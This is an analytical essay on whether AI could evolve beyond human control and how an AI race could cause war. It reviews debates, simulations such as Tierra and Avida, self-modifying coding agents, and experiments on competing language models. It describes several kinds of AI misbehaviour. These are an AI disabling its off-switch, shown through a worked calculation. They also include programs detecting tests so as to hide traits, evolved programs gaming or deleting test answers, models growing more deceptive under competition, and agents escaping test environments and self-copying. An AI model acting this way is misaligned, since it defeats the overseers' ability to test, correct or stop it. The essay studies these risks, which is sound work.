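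AI systems might also escape human control and then deliberately choose their own successors, which is neither controlled breeding nor blind evolution. Lo and Zhao call this agent-directed evolution and trace the idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who thought that artificial organisms might one day take control of their own evolution from humans. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent AI would leave its future to trial and error, and they see this as a reason to think that natural selection is losing its importance. It would be little comfort to people, though, because the AI would be doing the selecting instead of them.

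### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a warning about evolvable AI by the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as AI "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". For instance, an agent might inherit its instructions, its way of learning and its permission to rent servers from an earlier agent.

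Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Boudry and Friederich had made nearly the same distinction. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current techniques are "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that humans still set the coding tests that determine which versions of the system reproduce.

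Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect that the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence. A summary of their paper, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple and still manipulates the mammals it infects. The danger depends on whether a system can copy itself efficiently. Since AI and people depend on some of the same resources, such a system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. The rabies example shows that a manipulator needn't be clever. It is weaker evidence that a simple AI would get very far, because rabies had a long time to adapt to its hosts, and for most of that time they could not deliberately fight it.

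Containment would be difficult for the same reason that antibiotics lose their effect. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones alive to multiply. The three argue that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will likewise favour the systems best at evading it. In an invented case, a million copies of a program are loose on the internet and 100 of them can hide from security scans. Each scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the hiders. The hiders' share of the population rises from 0.01% to 0.9% after one scan, 45% after two and nearly 99% after three.

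But only about 74 copies are left by then, so the outcome depends on how fast the survivors multiply. If the hiders grow by less than 11% between scans, they still die out. If they double, the scans have bred a program that is better at hiding. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest, but it does have to remove copies faster than they multiply.

An evolving AI might also acquire new abilities without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria. A language model could predict what it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Boudry and Friederich are right that borrowing between lineages makes evolution less Darwinian. But borrowing also helps antibiotic resistance spread quickly, so a process can become more dangerous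 even as it becomes less Darwinian.

The paper's title warns of a "new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith used this term for a few events that changed how living things store and pass on information, such as the appearance of human language. In some of these events, creatures that once reproduced independently also joined into a new kind of individual, as single cells did when they formed animals. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates the two kinds of transition, because a new way of storing information need not create a new individual. Evolvable AI could qualify as a transition in information storage, since its traits would pass from one generation to the next as software. Szathmáry's warning that it may "replace or at least dominate humans" instead describes one lineage defeating another, which has happened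 many times in evolution without being a major transition.

Above all, the three want humans to keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and this control would have to be "absolute and complete". That would be a drastic change, because anyone can download, alter and copy an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work), and no central authority knows where all the copies are.

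### The exchange of July 2026

In July PNAS published a short version of Boudry's objections. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered only some of them in *Reply to Boudry*. Boudry then responded in *What Does AI Want?*

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues had criticised Boudry and Friederich for assuming a single breeder. Many companies, hobbyists and adversaries copy and alter AI models. Even if the original developer selects for docility, later users may select for holding people's attention or getting past filters. Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that medieval farmers bred crops and dogs in the same scattered way. He thinks AI is less likely to converge on any one type, selfish or otherwise, because different breeders want different things. The reply does not return to the subject.

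Boudry is right that AI is still being bred when many groups do the breeding. But their variety protects people only if a single bad lineage can't spread by itself, which was true of a farmer's vicious dog but may not be true of AI. If 1,000 groups breed AI independently, and each has a 0.1% chance of producing a system that copies itself and can't be recalled, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

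Farmers can select for tastier milk without making cows better at escaping. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which according to Müller and colleagues closes "the very gap that enables human control". Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In their reply, Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, but they offer no evidence for it and don't address chess. Chess is still a weak counterexample, because a chess program can only play chess. An agent that writes software and carries out tasks on the internet needs many of the abilities it would use to escape, whether or not it is inclined to.

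Breeders can also get traits they never selected for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment that gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 AI agents, charged each agent for the amount of text it produced, and replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of profitable ones. After 25 rounds the agents wrote about half as much, but their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong. Customers who checked the answers would soon notice the errors, but they might miss a trait that appears very rarely.

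Müller and colleagues expect evaluators of increasingly complex AI to miss rare catastrophic failures because they will see only its behaviour, as breeders see an animal's body but not its genes. Boudry accepts that this is probably true, but replies that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics for thousands of years. His reply shows that people can select for what they want without understanding how it works, but it doesn't answer the worry about rare failures. Testers who want to be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses need about three million tests without a failure, and even those tests don't cover situations that the testers never thought to create. Boudry and Friederich had earlier mentioned that breeding sometimes made potatoes poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. But a bad potato poisons only a few people before farmers stop planting it, which is far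 less harm than a catastrophic AI failure would do.

The two sides have come closer on deception. In April, Müller and colleagues said that AI models already show "deceptive competence". Boudry objected that this isn't evolution, because models learn from text by people, who sometimes lie, and so produce lies where the context calls for them. He said evolved deception would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. The reply largely concedes the point about origin, but says that deception creates leverage over humans "whether evolved or emerging from training". Boudry in turn accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. But he denies that it serves any selfish goal, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives people successfully.

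That is hard to reconcile with his other argument about deception, that AI companies always respond to it by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If companies remove the deception they catch, its survival does depend on not getting caught. Whether this effect is strong enough to matter is unknown, and neither side offers a measurement.

Boudry expects AI to escape and copy itself at some point, by accident or because someone wants it to, and agrees that it would then be very hard to eradicate. He doubts that this would be the end of the world. Computer viruses and security software have been in an arms race for decades, and defenders have caught up long before every computer was infected, even though some viruses alter their own code. Parasites, similarly, rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks only an AI that improved itself too quickly for anyone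 to respond could win permanently, and he finds that very implausible.

Müller and colleagues don't discuss computer viruses in their reply, but they could have quoted Boudry and Friederich, who class most viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they copy themselves without mutating. Experience with viruses is therefore weak evidence about programs that do evolve. The comparison with parasites is also doubtful, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas a self-sufficient AI would survive without humans. In a footnote, Boudry considers the more worrying precedent of humans driving several large animals to extinction near the end of the last ice age. He replies that those animals were dumb, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This is reasonable, provided that the domesticated AI is about as capable as the feral AI and stays domesticated.

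The April paper also asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say he misinterpreted them, and that they meant people already knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have restricted those routes with stricter rules. On this reading, the comparison is no longer evidence that a disaster is near, so Boudry's objection succeeds. He also doubts that anyone had mapped every route before the pandemic, and thinks it will be just as hard to predict which self-copying AIs will cause trouble. If he is right that prediction will be this hard, that is a reason for more caution.

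Müller and colleagues have better evidence of urgency. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry's response does not mention these tests, although they bear directly on his claim that AI is fully domesticated.

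A disagreement about how to act under uncertainty underlies all these points. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He writes that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and that several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots although it prevented more clots than it caused. The Rio principle partly meets this objection because it covers only cost-effective measures. But Müller and colleagues go further than the declaration, saying that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

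Boudry concedes that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but questions whether experts in machine learning know enough about what it means for a system to have goals. Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so they are closer in practice than they sound. Such a ban would be a small burden, since few people have a legitimate use for these agents. Central control over the copying of all AI would be far more burdensome, but the exchange never compares the two burdens.

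### Measuring evolvability

A ban also needs a definition of what it prohibits. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't easily use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into things they can measure. They want assessors to examine an AI agent and the software around it for five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
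- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting, further training or the merging of models.
- Some pressure decides which versions last, whether that is test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser, cloud servers or a robot.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of the prompts, memories and model parts in each version. They could not release an agent that acquires cloud computing on its own or deploys itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to show that shutdown still works in unfamiliar conditions.

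Despite the title of their letter, Rana and Singh mostly propose yes-or-no conditions. Companies already update many ordinary AI products, keep the versions that sell and connect them to the internet, so the last four properties may not separate breeding from uncontrolled evolution very well. Autonomous copying is the main property that distinguishes them. An obvious measure of it would be the average number of further copies each copy makes before someone deletes it, similar to the number epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. If the number stays below one, the lineage dies out. Rana and Singh do not suggest this or any other figure. Their records and signatures also rely on developers' cooperation, which criminals would not give and armies probably would not give in wartime.

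### Dangerous drives without evolution

AI might become dangerous without evolving. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that capable systems with very different goals will tend to seek survival and plentiful resources, because these make almost any goal easier to achieve. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich trace the argument to Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others, but set it aside.

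Let q be an AI's chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running, and p the chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)q. If it disables the switch, and doing so reduces q by c, it succeeds with probability q − c. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan whenever pq > c. With q at 80% and p at 10%, that is whenever c is below eight percentage points. The result applies to any goal and does not depend on the AI wanting to live. But developers can change it if they manage to give the AI a strong enough aversion to interfering with the switch. Omohundro allowed for this when he predicted that AIs would have a drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

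Boudry finds this much weaker than the evolutionary argument. In Quillette he wrote that it rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are related, whereas natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He also thinks the word "goal" misleads people, because an animal's goals are drives that it carries into every situation and that serve a deep impulse to survive, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the task. He says a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. *Instrumental succession* similarly objects that much speculation about AI assumes it will behave like a living organism.

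But the calculation above works without an animal's drives, as long as a system pursues a goal long enough for shutdown to interfere and takes shutdown into account when it plans. Boudry's picture of a model waiting for a question is out of date in this respect. In September 2026, as Lo and Zhao recount, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. By the company's account, about 10,000 agents worked together and reached it in about 88 hours. This partly fits Boudry's view, since he expects AI to consist of loose collections of models that carry out brief tasks, without any lasting self. The agents pursued a goal for days, but that alone is no evidence that they would have resisted being stopped.

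Séb Krier of Google criticised the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI may develop, for assuming that AI must arrive as a unitary entity with drives of its own. In a reply that Boudry quotes, the group said that people at the leading AI companies routinely talk about their models' motivations because this is useful and predictive, and that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals. Boudry seems right that Krier was asking whether any individual AI has coherent goals, not how many AIs there will be. The appeal to prediction is a better answer, but it is still insufficient. Boudry and Friederich accept that one can describe a chess program as trying to win, but nobody concludes from this that it will fight to stay switched on. Applying instrumental convergence to AI models requires evidence that they keep the same goals from one situation to the next and act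 to protect them.

The two explanations call for different precautions. If Boudry is right, people are fairly safe from selfish AI as long as they decide which systems reproduce. That control is not enough if instrumental convergence is right, because even the first copy of a capable system could have reasons to resist its operators. Armies have reason to worry in both cases, because a weapon is more useful if it keeps pursuing its objective and is hard for an enemy to disable.

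## Experiments and incidents with software that copies and changes itself

Self-copying programs have evolved without a human breeder since about 1990, but only in sealed simulations.

### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray ran the first successful experiments of this kind on a simulated computer called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he put a single 80-instruction program, which did nothing but copy itself, into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each copy received its own slices of processor time and made further copies. Once the programs filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. The simulator also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents. Ray set no goal and gave no scores, and programs became more common by leaving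 more copies before the reaper deleted them.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour to run. One of them began with a single flipped bit. The original program found its end by searching for a marker, and the mutation turned a different marker, halfway through the program, into a copy of it. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45. Its offspring had no copying instructions but could run a neighbour's, because Ray let programs execute each other's code, though not overwrite it.

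Programs that resisted this parasite then evolved, followed by a new parasite that overcame their resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved later and used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. They drove the parasites to extinction, leaving communities of closely related programs. Some of their descendants could copy themselves only in groups, which cheats later invaded. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger.

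Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted in *Evolving AI* (2026), claim that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation "even in very simple systems". Tierra supports their claim about cheating and parasitism. The best evidence on deception comes from Avida, a similar system that researchers at the California Institute of Technology created in 1993. Avida gives programs extra processor time for doing calculations chosen by the experimenter (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, 2013). *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a typical run, in which up to 3,600 programs share a grid for about 10,000 generations and each new program overwrites one of its parent's neighbours.

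*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop its programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system moved each new mutant to a separate test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying whenever they received those inputs.

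Ofria varied the inputs, but this only partly solved the problem. Some programs began doing the calculations that sped up their copying only part of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and could then copy itself quickly in the main population. Ofria finally succeeded by monitoring the main population and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors. Hendrycks's example of cheating on a test is Volkswagen's emissions software, whose engineers meant to cheat, but nobody intended the cheating in Avida, and the programs were far too simple to have intentions.

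The implications for software outside these simulations are much less clear. Ray had supplied a program that could already copy itself, and he designed Tierra's language to survive mutation. He wrote that virtually no possible programs in ordinary machine code work, so almost any random change is fatal. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, while Redcode, the language of a programming game called Core War, has about 100 billion, counting all the numbers that can accompany each command. Evolution in Tierra also did not make programs steadily more capable. Later researchers who measured the programs' complexity found no lasting growth, and new forms eventually stopped appearing. Tierra is good evidence that unsupervised selection favours selfish programs, but it does not show that selection makes them powerful.

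Language models have weakened the obstacle that Ray described. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a memory and try to crash one another. The model's changes were informed guesses instead of random errors. Programs that were each evolved to beat one opponent became specialists. Together they beat or matched 283 of 294 programs written by people, but a single one typically beat only about 28%. The researchers then required each new program to beat all its predecessors. The programs became better against a wide range of opponents, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour.

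Boudry argued that AI is unlikely to converge on one type because its many breeders want different things. The Core War result is compatible with this, since every run scored programs by the same rule. But it suggests that variety would shrink if the breeders were armies preparing to fight similar enemies.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see as a step towards uncontrolled evolution, breeds AI agents that write software. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and repeated this cycle 80 times:

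1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chances and having many offspring lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code.
3. The resulting agent attempts ten coding tasks, and goes on to larger sets if it does well.
4. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

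The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix faults in existing software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included a more precise editing tool and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains did not depend on the particular language model. With a newer model, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

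People controlled this process even more closely than Boudry's reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggests. Zhang and colleagues chose the coding tests and set the rules for picking parents and keeping offspring, which the agents could not alter. The underlying language model never changed. Selection was also gentler than in nature, because any agent that still worked stayed in the archive and could reproduce later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues confined the agents to isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

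They did warn that if the tests leave out safety, self-improvement could amplify a fault from one generation to the next. Older experiments show that people who set a test don't necessarily control the result, because the test can reward the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues describe a system called GenProg that evolved repairs for faulty software. Asked to fix a sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which the tests counted as correctly sorted. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files containing the right answers, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues chose such stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so they don't show how often this happens. In the GenProg cases, the researchers noticed the problem and corrected it.

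Since then, researchers have let the software control more of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, not just its own. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent called Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

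The largest departure is ELITE, presented in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026). Its agents modify themselves without feedback from coding tests, which the researchers use only afterwards to see whether the agents have improved. Boudry's main evidence that people still control the Darwin Gödel Machine is that they set its tests, and this argument does not apply to ELITE. Even so, people design the procedure, start each run and decide whether to use the result.

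### Competition between language models

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. In the sales task, for example, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. Another language model, playing 20 customers, chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning pitches. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. Finally, they tested it on 1,024 new products and had another model check its pitches for false claims.

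The table gives the results for text feedback. Gains are in percentage points above 50%, the share of contests a model would win against an equal opponent. The other figures are percentages of messages.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain in contests won | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections: gain in contests won | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
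| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: gain in contests won | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell. Human readers also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

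The paper's abstract makes the bargain look worse than these figures do. It reports relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media, although the absolute rate rose from under 2% to under 5%. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is from Llama and the second is from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that version of the experiment.

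Dishonesty appears to explain only a small part of the models' gains. Llama's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each of those extra dishonest pitches was certain to win, and an honest one would have had an even chance, they would account for only 0.16 of the 5.9 points gained. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives at most 1.6 of 7.5 points. Unless the checks missed a lot of dishonesty, most of it was a by-product of training that spread alongside useful traits, as the Price equation allows. This suggests that a company could remove most of the false claims without losing many customers.

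Training can damage safety even without competition. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined in every model tested after the models trained on data they had generated themselves, and that the decline accumulated over successive rounds. In the Price equation, this harm falls under the second term, which covers changes between a system and its successors, so reducing competition would do little to prevent it.

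In experiments cited by El and Zou, language models that interacted repeatedly also developed cooperation and shared social norms. But the models were cooperating with each other, and Hendrycks worries that AIs will do this and leave people out. Tierra's hyper-parasites also cooperated once nearly all their neighbours were relatives.

### Evidence from practice

Müller and colleagues point out that language models have copied themselves in tests. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI agents had left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic that year and broken into other systems. Neither kind of event is evolution, but the escapes undermine Boudry's description of AI as having undergone "total domestication for all of its history", because domestication requires that the breeder be able to keep the animals contained.

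Boudry's best practical evidence is that computer viruses have spread for decades without causing a catastrophe. The first program to copy itself from one computer to another, an experiment called Creeper, dates from the early 1970s, so the record covers about 55 years. Even taken at face value, this record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 5%, because at that level 55 years would pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty. The larger problem, as Boudry and Friederich accept, is that most viruses do not evolve. Ray thought this was fortunate, and his most urgent reason for confining Tierra to a simulated computer was the danger of viruses that did evolve. The record does show that defenders can keep up with programs that human attackers keep improving, which is reassuring about AI that criminals breed but less so about AI that improves itself.

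Open-weight models, by contrast, vary a great deal and pass on their changes, because people adjust them, merge them and publish the results. El and Zou altered the behaviour of two of them with a single training pass through about a thousand examples. But a model file does not copy itself. Each download and each adjustment needs a person, or a program that a person has set up. This is still breeding, because people direct it. That would change if agents began choosing, adjusting and launching models on their own, and the escapes suggest that preventing this may be difficult.

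Competition can also change the rules that companies set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Hendrycks's theory predicts this kind of change, because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. Since one company changed its own rule, this is closer to the learning in Lo and Zhao's models than to natural selection in the strict sense, which would require companies with such commitments to shrink while others took their place. Learning can happen much faster because no company has to go out of business first.

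A single case is also weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Competition evidently allows a short pause after an alarming event. An open-ended pause costs a company far more, and a company is least likely to keep a promise to act alone when that promise requires such a pause. Both companies made these decisions while the great powers were at peace with each other, so preventing a major war would not remove the commercial pressure to break such promises.

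### What would count as uncontrolled evolution

Rana and Singh suggest asking of any AI system whether it can "become a lineage". An observed case of uncontrolled evolution would require somewhat more. Programs outside a closed experiment would have to copy themselves, pass on changes to their copies, and leave more or fewer copies because of those changes. This would have to continue over several generations, without people choosing which programs survive. No known case meets all these conditions.

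| Case | Copies itself | Passes on changes | What decides which versions spread | Outside a closed experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Success at copying | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Within a fixed procedure | Yes | Coding tests chosen by researchers | No |
| Computer viruses | Yes | Hardly ever | Defenders, and attackers who write new versions | Yes |
| Open-weight models | No | Yes | People's choices | Yes |
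| Language models in self-copying tests | Yes | Not shown | No selection shown | No |

Tierra meets every condition except the last, and it fails that one only because Ray designed it to. Some language models can already copy themselves, an ability that Ray had to write into his first program by hand. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine show that such models can also make useful changes to an agent's code. The missing step is to combine these abilities in agents that can obtain computing power without anyone's permission.

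Investigators might take some time to recognise the combination if it occurred. Ray's simulator saved each new variant that bred true, together with the name of its parent, so he could reconstruct the whole family tree. Investigators of a program loose on the internet would have to reconstruct its ancestry from whatever copies they found, and they could not distinguish evolution from copying alone until several generations had passed.

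## How advanced AI could bring about a major war

AI could make a major war more likely even if it never evolves or escapes human control. A government that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming weapon may attack while it still can, largely regardless of how the rival develops the weapon.

### Why rivals fail to make a deal

War is hard to explain if leaders are rational, because both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing on the likely result in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each state ($50 in expected winnings minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

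More generally, let p be the chance that state A would beat state B, and let a and b be what A and B would each lose by fighting, even if they won, as fractions of what is at stake. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it widens as a and b grow.

States can still fail to agree on a split within the range if they disagree about p. In the example, no split satisfies both sides if each thinks it has more than a 70% chance of winning. Leaders often know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and can't simply announce them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, good spies had given Japan a clear picture of Russia's forces in north-east Asia, while the Tsar's government believed Japan would never dare to attack. The Russians would not have believed a Japanese boast, and a detailed explanation would have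 given away Japan's plans.

AI makes it harder for states to judge each other's military strength. Satellites can photograph tanks and data centres, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that it is far harder to tell from a distance what software a data centre is running. A state also can't prove that it has a powerful new cyberweapon without helping its enemy fix the weakness that the weapon exploits.

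*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, includes opposing views on whether a faster race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be safer. AGI means AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when nobody knows how close their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that racing already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends more on openness than on speed, but states racing each other have strong reasons to keep secrets.

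Even states that agree on all the facts may fight if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the state that attacks first in the $100 example has a 60% chance of winning. Each side needs at least $40 to make a surprise attack unattractive, so only splits between $40 and $60 are safe. If the attacker's chance is above 70%, no split is safe.

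AI that finds and hits targets quickly might increase the advantage of striking first. But Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars on its own. European leaders thought the advantage was very large in July 1914, yet they had already lived in peace for years with the same weapons. Fearon thinks it mostly narrows the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

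### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A preventive war is one that a state begins because it expects to be weaker later. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russia's army, and Austria's leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced that promise later. Fearon thinks these worries made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though they probably did not cause the war by themselves.

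Superintelligence could produce an extreme case. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state's rival will be able to dictate terms from next year. The most the rival can offer for peace is everything at stake this year, which counts as 1. If the state values each year at 90% of the year before, having everything for ever is worth 10. With an even chance of victory, a war now is worth 5 minus the state's losses from fighting. In Fearon's model, the state should therefore attack unless those losses would exceed 4, or 40% of the value of having everything for ever.

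The rival could avoid this war by credibly promising to share the benefits. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage, after which nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. The essay suggests that much better lie detection, or AI that would refuse to help its own government subdue other countries, could make the promise credible. Either would have to convince a government that already suspects it is being deceived.

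Fearon's general remedy is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too. The AI equivalent would be to share models or advanced chips with a rival, which is roughly the opposite of American export controls. Sharing them would also spread the technology that is dangerous according to premise 2.

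Large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war whether or not AI causes them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces both preventive and pre-emptive wars to such shifts. If AI strengthened all the great powers at about the same rate, they would have much less reason to start a preventive war. An article in Lawfare argues that the AI race has no finish line, so no country can win it permanently. On that view, the country in second place would do better to catch up than to attack.

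But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that expectations about AGI matter more for peace than how quickly it arrives. He considers preventive attack the most relevant path from the AGI race to war, and mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This is difficult because AI companies attract investors by promising that AGI will change everything.

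Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible methods of preventive attack. The targets could be chip factories, power stations or researchers. The country in the lead might also strike first. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might fight to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. However, Mueller points out that China may be content to let American companies make the breakthrough, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would only delay the research that China hoped to steal.

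### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons undermine both assumptions that made attack rational in the example. They can raise the losses from a war far above 40% of what is at stake, and they may prevent even a superintelligent rival from dictating terms. Fearon develops the second point in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, using North Korea as an example. It has a tiny economy and less than half South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In earlier centuries, a country with a much larger economy could build a much larger army and overrun its neighbour. A neighbour with nuclear weapons can now destroy the attacker's cities even if its army is losing.

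To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, at least one would survive 87% of the time.

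Missile defences face decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if the defences worked, an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country or send them by sea. Russia has been trying to develop weapons that missile defences can't stop, including Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

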